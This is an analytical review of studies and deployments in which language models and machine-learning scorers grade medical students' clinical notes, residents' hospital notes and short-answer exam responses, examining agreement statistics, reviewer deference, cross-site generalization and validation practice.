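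Approval to launch rested on a retrospective analysis of notes from earlier years, which covered 1,124 students, 10,175 notes and 156,978 scored items, or about 15 items per note. GPT-4's best result was agreement with expert graders on 89.7% of items, with a kappa of 0.79.

Those two figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, close to the minimum for items scored as credit or no credit. So the high agreement did not come from items that nearly everyone gets right. It still leaves about 1.6 disputed items per note, or 16 for a student who completes ten stations. The student's total barely changes if GPT-4 is more generous on half of these and stricter on the other half. If GPT-4 is more generous on all 16, the total rises by about ten percentage points, enough to turn many fails into passes.

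The rank correlation with the total examination score was 0.86. A rank correlation compares only the order of the students, so it can't show whether the machine grades too generously, but it gives some idea of how well the machine's scores identify the students whose notes a person should read. Nogales, Denizon and colleagues (2026) report in *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* that UT Southwestern reviewed the 17% of records belonging to the students with the lowest scores. Suppose that both sets of scores follow a bell curve and that 0.86 describes how well the machine's ranking matches the human one. About one in six of the students whom human graders would place in the lowest tenth would fall outside the machine's lowest 17%. In a class of 245, that is about four students whose weak notes nobody would reread. Some of these mismatches would come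 from the human grader's mistakes rather than the machine's.

Jamieson estimates that the system cut human effort by 91%, measured in items. If the fall notes had as many items as the earlier ones, the session produced about 38,000 items, and people scored about 3,400 of them. Rescoring every item in 17% of the records would have saved only 83%, so either the reviewers rescored only some of the items in those records or the two figures count different things. The saving in hours was probably smaller than 91%, because a grader may have to read the whole note to rescore one disputed item.

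The researchers also trained a much smaller open model, Llama-2-7B, on GPT-4's output, and report similar performance. A school can run such a model on its own computers, which keeps student records on site and prevents a vendor from changing the model between examinations. But the small model also learns GPT-4's mistakes, and a comparison of the two models would count those shared mistakes as agreement, so the school would have to compare the small model's scores directly with physicians' scores.

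The main results are agreement, effort and turnaround, none of which shows whether any student ended up better or worse off. The decisions on disputed scores come closer to showing this. According to Nogales and colleagues, reviewers at UT Southwestern sided with the machine about half as often as reviewers in their own study, which would be in roughly a third of disagreements. So among the students with most to lose, reviewers overruled the machine more often than they upheld it. This is a good argument for human review, but it also raises concern about the scores on notes that nobody reviewed.

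### Three years of use

The system, now called MAPLES, has since graded more than 7,000 encounters. Jamieson Lab's *UTSW Pilot Surpasses 7,000 AI-Graded Encounters* counts more than 3,200 students over three academic years. A class at the school has about 230 students, so many were presumably counted more than once. The school uses the grades for both formative and summative assessment.

Jamieson Lab's *About the Project* reports that the system's kappa with expert raters is now 0.830, compared with 0.732 between human raters. As with the essay scores at Southern Illinois, the gap could exist simply because the machine's scores contain less random error. If kappa behaves like a correlation here, a perfect machine could reach at most the square root of 0.732, or about 0.86. A result of 0.83 would then mean that the machine captures nearly everything the raters have in common. This is impressive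 if both figures come from the same raters and notes, and if the experts scored without seeing the machine's scores, since seeing a score makes an expert more likely to give the same one.

The lab's descriptions of the human review differ. *About the Project* describes mandatory review of the roughly 20% of scores in which the system has least confidence. Jamieson Lab's *SAIL 2026*, a summary of a conference poster, describes a review that gives priority to lower-performing students and sends large disagreements between the machine and a human grader to faculty. The school may use both rules, but they catch different mistakes, and neither catches a weak note that the system confidently scores as good. Reviewing lower-performing students protects those who lost points unfairly. Reviewing uncertain scores helps only if the system tends to be uncertain when it is wrong, which the school can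 check by comparing error rates at different levels of confidence.

The system is now also used for much more than its fall 2023 task. UT Southwestern's *AI Innovations in Medical Education* (2026) describes rubrics for students on clinical placements that cover summarising the patient's problem, drawing up a differential diagnosis and planning treatment. One five-station pediatrics examination combines written notes with audio and video. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (Geathers, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4, working from transcripts of 2,027 recorded encounters, reached a kappa of 0.88 with human graders on one rubric item, whether the student summarised the patient's medical history.

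Agreement on whether a note mentions a nocturnal cough does not show that the same system can judge a differential diagnosis, and the school seems to accept this. In its 2026 article, the school says it will now begin "the hard work of validating these methods", although some of the grades already count. A $300,000 grant will extend the system to five more University of Texas medical schools over 18 months. The plan in Jamieson Lab's *Scaling AI-Based OSCE Assessment Across Six UT Medical Schools* puts the cross-institutional validation studies in the last phase, after deployment. Each school can grade old notes before new ones, which would give it some local evidence before any student depends on the result.

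### Who decided which score was correct

The retrospective test at UT Southwestern used expert graders as the standard. In other studies of student notes, the choice of standard changed the results so much that the studies' error rates can't be compared directly.

Burke, Hoang and colleagues (*Assessing the Ability of a Large Language Model*, 2024) used notes that 168 first-year students at the Uniformed Services University wrote about the same simulated patient with sudden shortness of breath. The rubric had 85 elements, some with a list of acceptable wordings, and the researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each element's meaning was in the note. Four standardized patients each scored the notes of a quarter of the students. The standardized patients got 1,023 of 14,280 scores wrong (7.2%), and ChatGPT got 145 wrong (1.0%).

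One reviewer decided which scores were wrong, and a second checked those decisions. Burke and colleagues do not describe blinding the reviewers to which scores came from ChatGPT. They also counted missing answers as errors, so some of the standardized patients' errors may be boxes they forgot to fill in.

ChatGPT's error rate would have been between 6% and 8%, instead of 1%, if the researchers had followed the usual practice of treating the human scores as correct. This range follows from the two error counts. If every score is either right or wrong, ChatGPT and the standardized patients must have disagreed on between 878 and 1,168 scores.

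The study is good evidence that even an early language model could find listed facts in a note more accurately than standardized patients could. It provides little evidence about reasoning, as Burke and colleagues acknowledge. The rubric gave points for evidence supporting each of three diagnoses, but an element counted if it was in the note, whether or not the student drew the right conclusion from it.

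In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT Versus Human Proctors*, Thomas, Szalacha and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result with a stronger model. One family physician had graded 127 notes by third-year students on a 28-point rubric. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same rubric and the instruction "Use this rubric to grade the following response."

| Part of the note | Maximum | Physician's mean (SD) | ChatGPT's mean (SD) |
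|---|---|---|---|
| History | 7 | 6.30 (0.86) | 6.66 (0.48) |
| Physical examination | 7 | 5.50 (1.62) | 5.65 (0.69) |
| Diagnosis and thought process | 9 | 7.45 (1.29) | 6.86 (0.43) |
| Treatment plan | 5 | 3.89 (1.16) | 4.94 (0.29) |
| Total | 28 | 23.13 (2.84) | 24.11 (1.27) |

The mean totals differ by only one point, partly because ChatGPT's differences from the physician offset each other. ChatGPT scored treatment about a point higher than the physician did and diagnosis more than half a point lower. It also gave most students nearly the same score. With the honors threshold at 80%, 63.8% of the notes qualified under the physician's grades and 92.9% under ChatGPT's. The difference in means is 0.34 of the physician's standard deviation, more than twice the 0.15 allowed by the 2012 framework.

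In this study, ChatGPT's scores explained less than 10% of the variation in the physician's scores (R² between 0.01 and 0.098). A single physician set the standard and nobody checked those grades, so the poor agreement could be due to the physician's errors. But if ChatGPT had measured exactly what the physician was trying to measure, R² would have roughly equalled the reliability of the physician's scores, and the physician would have had to grade almost at random to produce values this low. ChatGPT's comments also suggest that ChatGPT was at fault. It gave credit for myasthenia gravis, a diagnosis that was not in the rubric and did not fit the case, and for ordering a "panel for blood disorders", which is too vague to be a real test.

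Thomas and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT graded the history and physical examination reliably and could take over grading those parts. The two graders' average scores for the physical examination were close, but their scores were weakly related on every part of the note. Close averages don't show that the graders agreed on individual students, since giving all 127 students 5.65 points for the physical examination would match the average just as well.

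Much of the contrast with Burke and colleagues probably arises because one team asked for a yes or no on each element and the other asked for a grade on the whole note. According to *Scoring with Rubrics*, an online guide based on experience with OSCE notes, language models tend to do worse when they apply long criteria all at once, though newer models have improved. All the note studies with named models used ones released between 2022 and 2024, and current models are far stronger. A school should expect fewer of these mistakes today, but it still has to decide whose score counts as correct.

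### Step-by-step prompting in Spain

Nogales and colleagues used 79 records that students at the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria wrote in Spanish after seeing simulated patients. Professors had already graded the records with a rubric of 48 or 49 yes-or-no items. The researchers compared two types of prompt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. One gave the model a single worked example. The other, a chain-of-thought prompt, told the model to look for direct mentions of the item, then for synonyms and abbreviations, and then to check the context before answering yes or no.

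Claude did better than Llama with both prompts. In Claude's results below, sensitivity is the share of items the professors credited that Claude also credited, and specificity is the share of items the professors did not credit that Claude also did not credit.

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example, original grades | 86.4% | 93.5% | 65.2% | 90.3% |
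| Step by step, original grades | 85.0% | 94.2% | 59.5% | 89.6% |
| Step by step, grades corrected after review | 94.6% | 98.1% | 83.3% | 96.2% |

Step-by-step prompting was no improvement when measured against the original grades. Nogales and colleagues describe it as better on every measure except accuracy, but before the review it led only on sensitivity. Its benefit was that each answer came with reasons a person could check. Three experienced professors reviewed 536 disagreements between Claude and the original graders and decided 342 of them (63.8%) in Claude's favour. The higher accuracy in the last row comes from correcting the original grades, not from a change in the model. The researchers report no corrected figures for the one-example prompt, whose results would probably have improved too.

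Reviewing only the disputed items can only raise the machine's measured accuracy. The professors did not reread the 3,046 items on which Claude and the original grader agreed, and some of those grades were presumably wrong. If both had made the same mistake on 5% of them, Claude's accuracy would be about 90%, not 94.6%. The review is a fairer comparison of the two graders, because any shared mistakes would count equally against both. Claude was wrong on 194 of the disputed items and the original grader on 342.

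After the corrections, Claude's mistakes still mostly favoured the student. It credited about one in six of the items missing from a record. Suppose a record really contains 32 of 48 items, or 67%. At its error rates, Claude would on average find 31 of the 32 and wrongly credit about three of the other 16, for a score of 34, or 71%. This student would pass under the 70% requirement the school uses for other clinical skills.

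According to Nogales and colleagues, UT Southwestern reviews only low scorers. This practice is badly suited to a grader that more often scores weak students too high, because the inflated scores move those students out of the group that gets reviewed. Reviewing low scorers most easily catches the less common error, in which the grader misses a finding. But some models are too strict. In another Spanish study that Nogales and colleagues cite, GPT-4 gave 96 students lower scores than experts did because it applied the checklist too literally. A school can't know whether its own grader scores too high or too low until it has checked both strong and weak notes.

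### Seventeen thousand runs

Four physicians on an NBME fellowship for medical educators have developed another language model grader for student notes. One of them, Tama Thé, told NBME that they ran it 17,000 times without a single hallucination, meaning false or nonsensical output. If the runs were independent and somebody checked every one, the true hallucination rate is very probably below about 0.02%. But NBME's *Research fellows tap technology to break down barriers and fuel learning* (2026) gives no agreement figure, and a grader that never invents a finding can still score a note incorrectly by overlooking one. If the 17,000 runs include many repeats of the same notes, they mainly test consistency, and a model can consistently overlook the same finding.

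Thé also estimates that the grader would save his school 432 physician hours a year, though the actual saving would depend on how many notes physicians still reread. The fellows are publishing their prompts, software and instructions, so other schools will be able to test the grader on notes whose scores they trust.

### Deference, appeals and writing for the checklist

The 2014 *Standards* count the consequences of testing as validity evidence. The consequences of grading notes by machine depend largely on what reviewers and students do once they know how the machine works.

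Jamieson Lab's *MAPLES Walkthrough* describes the screen a faculty reviewer at UT Southwestern sees, with the student's note and the recording on one side and the machine's score for each item, its reasons and the evidence it cites on the other. The reviewer can accept the score, or change it and record why. This makes reviewing fast, but it also makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. The display makes wrongly credited findings easier to catch than missed ones. The reviewer can check a wrongly credited finding against the phrase the machine cites, but has to search the whole note for a missed one.

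A high acceptance rate doesn't show whether reviewers defer to the machine. Reviewers who accept 95% of its scores may have checked them carefully and found them accurate, or they may be tired and approving scores without checking. A school could test this by hiding the machine's score on a random tenth of the items and comparing the grades reviewers give with and without it. It could also plant a few wrong scores in a practice set and count how many the reviewers correct.

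Deference can distort research in the same way. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliably Score Open-Ended Question Assessments*, faculty read GPT-4's explanations when deciding whether its score or their colleagues' was correct, and later rounds used the corrected scores as the standard. A persuasive but wrong explanation could lead faculty to record a machine error as the correct score. Nogales and colleagues took more care by having professors reassess each disputed item independently and consult the model's reasoning only for the final decision. The professors still knew that the machine and a colleague had disagreed on every item they reviewed.

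The UT Southwestern records are clearly better for appeals than those from INCITE, which couldn't always show where it had found a match. The export from MAPLES includes the evidence, the machine's score and its explanation, the final faculty score and the reviewer's comments. A student who lost a point for not recording a fever can cite the sentence that mentions it. The machine's explanation is weaker evidence. A language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the score, so appeals should be decided on the note and the rubric.

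The number of appeals is a poor measure of accuracy because students don't appeal when they are given points they didn't earn. A school that relied on appeals and on reviews of weak students would see almost only errors that lowered scores. It could easily conclude that its grader was too strict and loosen the rubric when it should have tightened it. Rereading a small random sample of all notes, including the best ones, would prevent this with little extra work.

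Students adapt to checklists whether a person or a machine applies them. *Scoring with Rubrics* describes candidates who submit the same note for several cases to collect points for generic entries such as normal vital signs. Its sample rubric therefore instructs the model to give no score to a note about a different condition. This rule blocks reused notes, but not a long list of routine negatives added to an otherwise genuine note. The prompt in the Spanish study gave credit for any mention of a symptom, including a denial. That is reasonable if the student asked the patient about the symptom, but "no headache, no fever, no swelling" earns three points even if the student never asked.

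A grader that reads only the note cannot tell whether the student performed the examinations recorded in it. The students in Thomas and colleagues' study were told to record only the examinations they had performed, and the physician who graded their notes had to trust them. The simulation center at UT Southwestern films every encounter, and MAPLES can already grade physical examination items from video, so graders there can check whether a student listened to the lungs before writing that they were clear.

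## Trainees' hospital notes scored at two institutions

Examiners know the diagnosis in a simulated case in advance, so they can list what a good note should contain. No such list exists for a real patient, so software that scores hospital notes has to assess how the writer presents the reasoning, whatever the diagnosis.

Researchers at New York University (NYU) have built several such scorers for notes by residents, who are qualified doctors in specialty training. In 2025, they and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati published what they describe as the first study to apply language models to doctors' reasoning in real hospital records at more than one institution. The study is also relevant to notes by medical students, who are less advanced than residents, because it tests whether a scorer built in one place works in another. A school that buys or borrows a scorer assumes that it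 will work there, as part of the generalization inference.

### Points for showing the reasoning

A resident's admission note includes an assessment of what is probably wrong and why. *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes Revised-IDEA, a rubric for scoring that assessment. It gives up to four points for a summary of the case and up to two for each of three other elements.

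| Element | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | None | Implied, ranked only by implication, or given as a category such as "cardiac" | Explicit and explicitly ranked |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | None | One objective finding | Two or more |
| Explanation of alternatives | None | One objective finding for at least one alternative | Two or more for at least one alternative |

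This invented assessment would earn all six points: "Most likely heart failure, given leg swelling and a raised jugular venous pressure. Pneumonia is less likely, with no fever and a clear chest X-ray." It would still earn them if the patient turned out to have a blood clot in the lung. The physicians who developed the rubric couldn't see the rest of the chart, so they judged whether a note showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate.

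Counting findings makes it easier for raters to agree. Three raters who scored the same notes reached an intraclass correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.55 on 15 notes scored with an older version that didn't describe each score level. But two trivial findings can score as high as two informative ones.

Schaye, Guzman and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Automated Assessment*, built the first scorer from 414 rated notes. They left the case summary out of the score because it was too complex for the software, and called a note high quality if it earned at least three of the other six points. A program extracted the passage about the patient's main problem and counted the different diseases named, the uses of 91 phrases that signal reasoning (such as "most likely" and "consistent with"), and how many of those phrases appeared within five words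 of a disease. A logistic regression turned the counts into a probability that the note was high quality. On 205 new notes, the model agreed with a physician at a kappa of 0.67.

That is respectable for a score based on three counts, but none of them includes the findings that support a diagnosis. A resident could raise the score by writing "most likely" next to more diseases without giving any evidence for them.

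### From New York to Cincinnati

For the newer scorers, Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, collected 700 admission notes from NYU and 450 from Cincinnati, dated July 2020 to December 2021. They kept 155 NYU notes and 92 Cincinnati notes from the second half of 2023 for a final test. They scored the differential from 0 to 2 as before but merged the two explanation scores into one, also from 0 to 2, because the software distinguished them poorly.

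Most notes had a single rater. Two raters scored 76 of the NYU notes, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83 for the differential and 0.77 for the explanation. One rater from NYU and two from Cincinnati scored 20 Cincinnati notes, and the corresponding coefficients were 0.83 and 0.84. This shared scoring helped check whether the two hospitals applied the same standards. But the researchers describe the statistic as a measure of consistency, so it would probably miss a constant difference in strictness between the hospitals.

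The simplest of the three scorers used a program the researchers had trained at NYU to mark diagnoses and ranking phrases. Fixed rules then gave 0 for fewer than two diagnoses, 2 for two diagnoses with an explicit ranking, and 1 for anything else. As stated, these rules don't quite match the rubric, which gives 1 to "cardiac or pulmonary cause". The rules give that phrase 0 because it names no specific diagnosis.

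The other two scorers were small language models that sort notes into categories without explaining their choices. NYUTron was trained on 7.25 million of NYU's clinical notes, and GatorTron, which is openly available, was trained on 82 billion words of clinical text. The researchers tuned both on the rated NYU notes. Cincinnati could not test NYUTron because the data-sharing contract was still pending. It ran the rule-based scorer unchanged and retrained GatorTron's explanation model on its own notes. Because it had fewer notes and less computer memory, it tuned the original GatorTron to predict all three differential scores at once instead of retraining NYU's three separate models.

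The main measure for the language models is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model gives a higher value to a randomly chosen note that belongs in a category than to a randomly chosen note that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On the 2020–2021 notes, the scorers that both hospitals tried had these results:

| Scorer and category | Measure | NYU | Cincinnati |
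|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, differential 0 | F1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Rules, differential 1 | F1 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Rules, differential 2 | F1 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GatorTron, differential 0 | AUROC | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| GatorTron, differential 1 | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| GatorTron, differential 2 | AUROC | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GatorTron, explanation 2 or lower | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.72 |

(The paper's 0.73 for GatorTron at NYU lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.85, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.)

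The rule-based program performed almost as well at the second hospital, even without retraining. One likely reason is that it doesn't have to find every diagnosis. Its F1 for finding diagnoses was a mediocre 0.68, but a note that lists five diagnoses gets the same score if the program finds only three. GatorTron's performance seems to have dropped more, even with local training, but its confidence interval for explanations at Cincinnati runs from 0.51 to 0.93, or from near chance to excellent. The comparison is also not a clean test of transfer, because the two hospitals trained the differential diagnosis models differently.

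Neither language model could identify notes with the middle score, 1, for the differential. NYUTron's AUROC for this score was 0.57, perhaps because the score covers several different faults, such as a vague list and a specific list with no ranking. The researchers therefore gave a 1 to any note that the other two models had classified as neither a 0 nor a 2. At NYU, 79% of the notes given a 1 this way were scored correctly.

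Each hospital then ran its best scorers on the 2023 notes. NYUTron reached an AUROC of 0.87 for a missing differential, 0.89 for a full one and 0.85 for a full explanation. At Cincinnati, the rules reached an F1 of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.80 for the three differential scores, and GatorTron reached an AUROC of 0.75 for explanations. The evidence at Cincinnati was therefore weakest for judging whether the writer backs up the diagnoses, which is the judgment closest to clinical reasoning.

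### What changes between hospitals

A scorer can fail at a new hospital by extracting the wrong text from the notes. The 2022 program started at phrases such as "presents with" and stopped at a second hash sign or at terms like "ppx" (short for prophylaxis) and "code status". In a hospital where residents number their problems and write "prophylaxis" in full, it could continue into the plans for unrelated conditions and count the diseases named there. The 2025 study needed different methods to extract the passage at NYU and Cincinnati.

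Templates change what residents write in their notes. *The electronic health record as a teaching and learning tool*, a 2025 review, describes family medicine residents who got a template for recording asthma severity and a one-hour lecture. The share of charts that recorded severity rose from 24% to 44%. Prescriptions of inhaled steroids also rose, so care seems to have changed as well as documentation. Still, if one hospital's template has a field for "most likely diagnosis" and another's has an empty box, their residents' scores are not comparable.

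Copied text is another problem. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025) lists carrying text forward from older notes without editing it as one of the habits that lower note quality. A resident who copies a colleague's well-argued assessment would get credit for the colleague's reasoning, and hospitals probably differ in how often this happens.

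The two institutions' patients also differ, which could affect the scores. In the 2020–2021 notes, about 17% of NYU's patients had an infection as the primary diagnosis, compared with 2% of Cincinnati's, and 20% were over 80, compared with 7%. In *Artificial intelligence based assessment of clinical reasoning documentation*, Schaye, DiTullio, Sartori and colleagues (2025) ran the 2022 model on 37,750 notes from two NYU hospitals, in Manhattan and Brooklyn. The odds of a high-quality rating were 1.58 times as high for notes about infections as for notes about a reference group of diagnoses. They were 2.18 times as high for patients with the most existing illnesses as for patients with none. If half the notes about patients with no existing illnesses were rated high-quality, about 69% of the notes about patients with the most would be.

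The researchers interpret this as better documentation for more complex patients. The result may be partly an artefact, because one of the model's three inputs is the number of diseases named, and a resident has more diseases to name when a patient has five chronic illnesses. Human ratings of notes on more and less complex patients would settle the question.

Evidence for the model also varied between the two hospitals. In 2022, 27% of first-year residents' notes were rated high quality, compared with 39% of third-years' notes, and the researchers counted this difference as validity evidence. In the larger study, notes improved with seniority only in Brooklyn. The researchers suggest that Manhattan's first-years had little room to improve, but only 66% of those residents' notes were rated high quality.

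Newer language models need no local training. NYU Langone Health reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could assess notes across specialties without special training in each. It called this generalizability, but the finding came from one health system. Kim, Gelfinbein and Gencerliler found GPT-4's feedback on 64 inpatient notes no worse than physicians' feedback in usefulness and clarity, but this is little evidence of whether its scores would be accurate at another hospital.

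### How the share of weak notes changes precision

When a scorer's task is to flag weak notes, its precision depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and how common weak notes are:

precision = (sensitivity × share weak) / (sensitivity × share weak + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share weak))

In this invented example, an automated system scores 1,000 notes at each of two hospitals. It flags 80% of weak notes (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

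| | Hospital A, 15% weak | Hospital B, 35% weak |
|---|---|---|
| Weak notes flagged | 120 of 150 | 280 of 350 |
| Other notes flagged | 85 of 850 | 65 of 650 |
| Precision | 120 of 205 (59%) | 280 of 345 (81%) |
| Weak notes among those not flagged | 30 of 795 (4%) | 70 of 655 (11%) |

The scorer performs equally well at both hospitals, but two in five of its warnings at hospital A are wrong. Its warnings are more reliable at hospital B, but the absence of a warning is less reliable there.

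Such shifts also happen within one hospital. The share of notes with no differential rose from 15.6% in the earlier set to 35.5% in 2023 at NYU, and fell from 26.7% to 18.5% at Cincinnati. NYUTron's results show how these shifts affect precision. For notes with no differential, its AUROC, which does not depend on their share, fell slightly from 0.91 to 0.87, while the area under its precision-recall curve, roughly its average precision over all cut-offs, rose from 0.72 to 0.79. For notes with a full differential, whose share dropped from 62.4% to 34.8%, the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.89 and the average precision fell from 0.89 to 0.86. Average precision alone would therefore have given the wrong impression of whether each of the two models had improved.

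The paper doesn't explain why NYU's notes changed so much. Residents may have written worse differentials, or the single raters may have become stricter. Rerating some of the old notes alongside the new ones would help distinguish these explanations.

### Feedback first, grades later

Schaye and colleagues intend the 2025 scores for feedback, for which they consider an AUROC above 0.70 acceptable, and say that high-stakes use would need a higher standard. Cincinnati's AUROC of 0.75 for explanations means that, given one note with a full explanation and one without, the model ranks the wrong one higher about a quarter of the time. A resident can disregard such a mistake on a practice dashboard if the dashboard makes clear that mistakes are common.

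The project originally had broader aims. *NBME's Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Automated Workplace-Based Assessment*, a summary of its grant, lists two aims, one of which was to gather evidence for summative use, such as grading, under Messick's framework. In 2022 the researchers also planned to compare scores with residents' official ratings for record-keeping. A link between note scores and diagnostic errors would be more convincing, and they name it as a subject for future work.

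A different project offers an example of such evidence. In *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* (2026), AI scores of interns' records correlated at 0.579 with their scores on the Mini-CEX, in which a supervisor watches and rates a patient encounter. The two measures therefore share about a third of their variation. That is encouraging, but the interns' general diligence could account for some of the correlation.

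There is little evidence on the consequences of using the scores. Schaye, Kudlowitz and colleagues, in *Increasing Feedback on Residents' Clinical Reasoning Documentation Using Machine Learning*, gave 12 residents a dashboard of their results from the earlier model during two weeks of night shifts. The residents' notes did not improve significantly overall. Those who looked at the dashboard more often improved more (a correlation of 0.70), but this may be because keen residents both check dashboards and work on their notes. The residents asked for more specific advice than a label of high or low quality.

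A few notes per resident would also be far too little evidence for ranking residents, because ratings of notes by the same resident correlated at only about 0.08 among the 37,750 notes. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a resident's average would need about 46 notes to reach a reliability of 0.80, and ten notes would give 0.47. Manhattan's residents averaged 45 notes each over the whole study. Each additional note in a shift also had 7% lower odds of a high rating, so ranking residents could penalise those with the busiest shifts.

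### A check for the next school

A second school should start by reading a sample of the passages the software extracts, to see whether they contain the reasoning. The two-site study strongly supports this step, since neither hospital could use the other's method. Next, local raters and someone from the original site should score the same local notes. Cincinnati did this with 20 notes, which is enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding of the rubric but not a small difference in strictness.

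The school should then run the scorer unchanged on a random sample of its own notes and count the false positives and false negatives at the cut-off it plans to use. The sample has to be random because enriching it with good notes would distort the measured precision. In the 2022 study, 47% of the development notes were high quality only because the researchers sought out good ones. The cut-off and the exclusions should also be recorded. The 2022 paper reports that the model rated 31.1% of notes from July 2019 to March 2020 as high quality, while the larger study reports 49.9% for July 2019 to February 2020. Different cut-offs or exclusion rules could explain the gap.

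If the scorer does badly, the school can retrain it and test it again on later notes, as both hospitals did. Cincinnati's later set was small, with only 17 notes that had no differential. If a scorer caught 14 of 17 such notes, its true sensitivity could be from about 57% to 96%. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within ten points takes about 60 weak notes, or about 330 notes in all if weak notes are as common as they were at Cincinnati.

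The school should also compare error rates between kinds of patient and between day and night shifts, because the older model tended to give higher scores to notes about patients with many illnesses. The 2025 results for the newer scorers do not include such a comparison.

The check needs repeating whenever the way people write notes changes. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026) describes the rapid spread of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, including a pilot with residents. A scorer tuned on notes from 2021 had no such drafts in its tuning data, and a school would first have to establish how much of the note's assessment the resident wrote.

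## General-purpose language models as markers of short answers

General-purpose language models, like those that graded student notes at UT Southwestern, can also mark short answers, without the local tuning that NYUTron and ACTA needed. A teacher can give the model the question, a sample answer, the marking guidance and the students' answers, and get marks back in minutes. Medical schools have tried this on old examination answers, and the models' agreement with human markers ranged from almost none to nearly as high as agreement between humans.

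### Three physicians and six models in Paris

For *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026) collected 902 answers to 12 questions from examinations on liver and digestive disease at Sorbonne University. Three physicians from the research team marked each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, then marked them all again at least three months later. The standard for each answer was the mark that at least two of the physicians gave in the first round.

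The six models received each question with examples of correct answers (typically three or four), the scoring rule, and the teacher's marking guidance if there was any. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

| Marker | With the physicians' majority, first and second run | With itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 0.82, 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77, 0.79 | 0.85 |
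| Mistral Pro | 0.63, 0.56 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.54 (one run) | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.29, 0.31 | – |

Any two of the physicians agreed at a QWK of 0.90 to 0.92, so Claude Sonnet 4 looks almost as good as a physician. The comparison slightly overstates its performance, because Claude was compared with the majority mark of three physicians, which is more reliable than one physician's mark. If QWK behaves like a correlation here, an equally reliable fourth physician would agree with the panel at about 0.94. Claude is still close to that, and its average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 marks on questions worth one mark.

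GPT-5 easily passes the 2012 framework's 0.70 threshold for agreement, but it falls 0.12 to 0.14 below the average agreement between two physicians, which is more than the 0.10 drop the framework allows. The 0.70 threshold alone would have missed this shortfall.

The two runs of o3 show why a model should be tested more than once. Its QWK was 0.82 in the first run and 0.89 in the second, although the model, prompt and answers were the same. Unweighted kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, barely changed (0.78 and 0.79), so the first run probably had more of the worst errors, in which a right answer gets no marks or a wrong one gets full marks.

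Physicians also sometimes disagree with their own earlier marks. One of the three had agreement of 0.91 and 0.92 with the other two physicians but only 0.85 with their own earlier marks. Another was almost perfectly self-consistent, at 0.98.

Sidali and colleagues put many answers to the same question into one prompt. This is cheap, but a student's mark could depend on which answers come before theirs in the list. A school can check for this by shuffling the list and marking it again. Long lists might also explain some of GPT-4o's average error of nearly 0.4 marks out of one, because the model could have given marks to the wrong answers. Sidali and colleagues did not test either possibility, though they acknowledge that order and context may have had an effect.

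### A severe marker in Sydney

Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*, got a far worse result. They used 557 answers by 215 students on a postgraduate online course in mechanical ventilation at the University of Sydney. The answers came from three case-based assignments set between 2020 and 2024, and one human expert's mark for each answer served as the standard. A version of GPT-4 marked every answer in five separate sessions, using the same rubric as the expert, and the researchers averaged its marks.

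The model's marks were on average 1.34 points lower than the human marks on a ten-point scale. More than 60% differed from the human mark by over one point, the largest difference the researchers would accept in a high-stakes examination. The intraclass correlation for individual marks was only 0.086.

The five sessions agreed well with each other, even though the model disagreed with the expert. Jade and Yartsev measured this agreement between sessions with a generalizability coefficient, the share of variation in the five-session average that reflects real differences between answers. The coefficient is 0.87 in the abstract and 0.93 in the results section, and the published variances fit the higher figure.

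The model's marks would be less consistent if a school ran it only once. About 71% of the variation in marks came from differences between answers. Nearly all the rest came from the model giving the same answer different marks in different sessions, although the researchers had set it to be as predictable as possible. The reliability of one session is therefore about 0.71. Averaging five sessions removes most of this noise, but it can't remove the 1.34 points, because every session was about equally severe.

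Severity of this size would fail many students who would otherwise have narrowly passed. Suppose that students' marks follow a bell curve with an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the pass mark is 5. About 16% of students fail. If a machine takes 1.34 points off every mark, the average falls to 5.16 and about 46% fail with the same answers.

The school could correct a uniform drop by adding 1.34 points to every mark or lowering the pass mark to 3.66, and the same 16% would fail as before. However, the Sydney model's errors were not uniform. The intraclass correlation was only 0.27, even in the form that ignores a constant difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 60% of the marks would still be more than one point from the expert's after the correction.

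The published figures imply an ordinary correlation of roughly 0.35 between the model and the expert. If whole assignments had the same correlation and each marker failed 16 students in 100, only about five students would fail with both. About 11 of the 16 students the model failed would have passed with the expert. Comparing the markers' average scores or pass rates would not reveal this.

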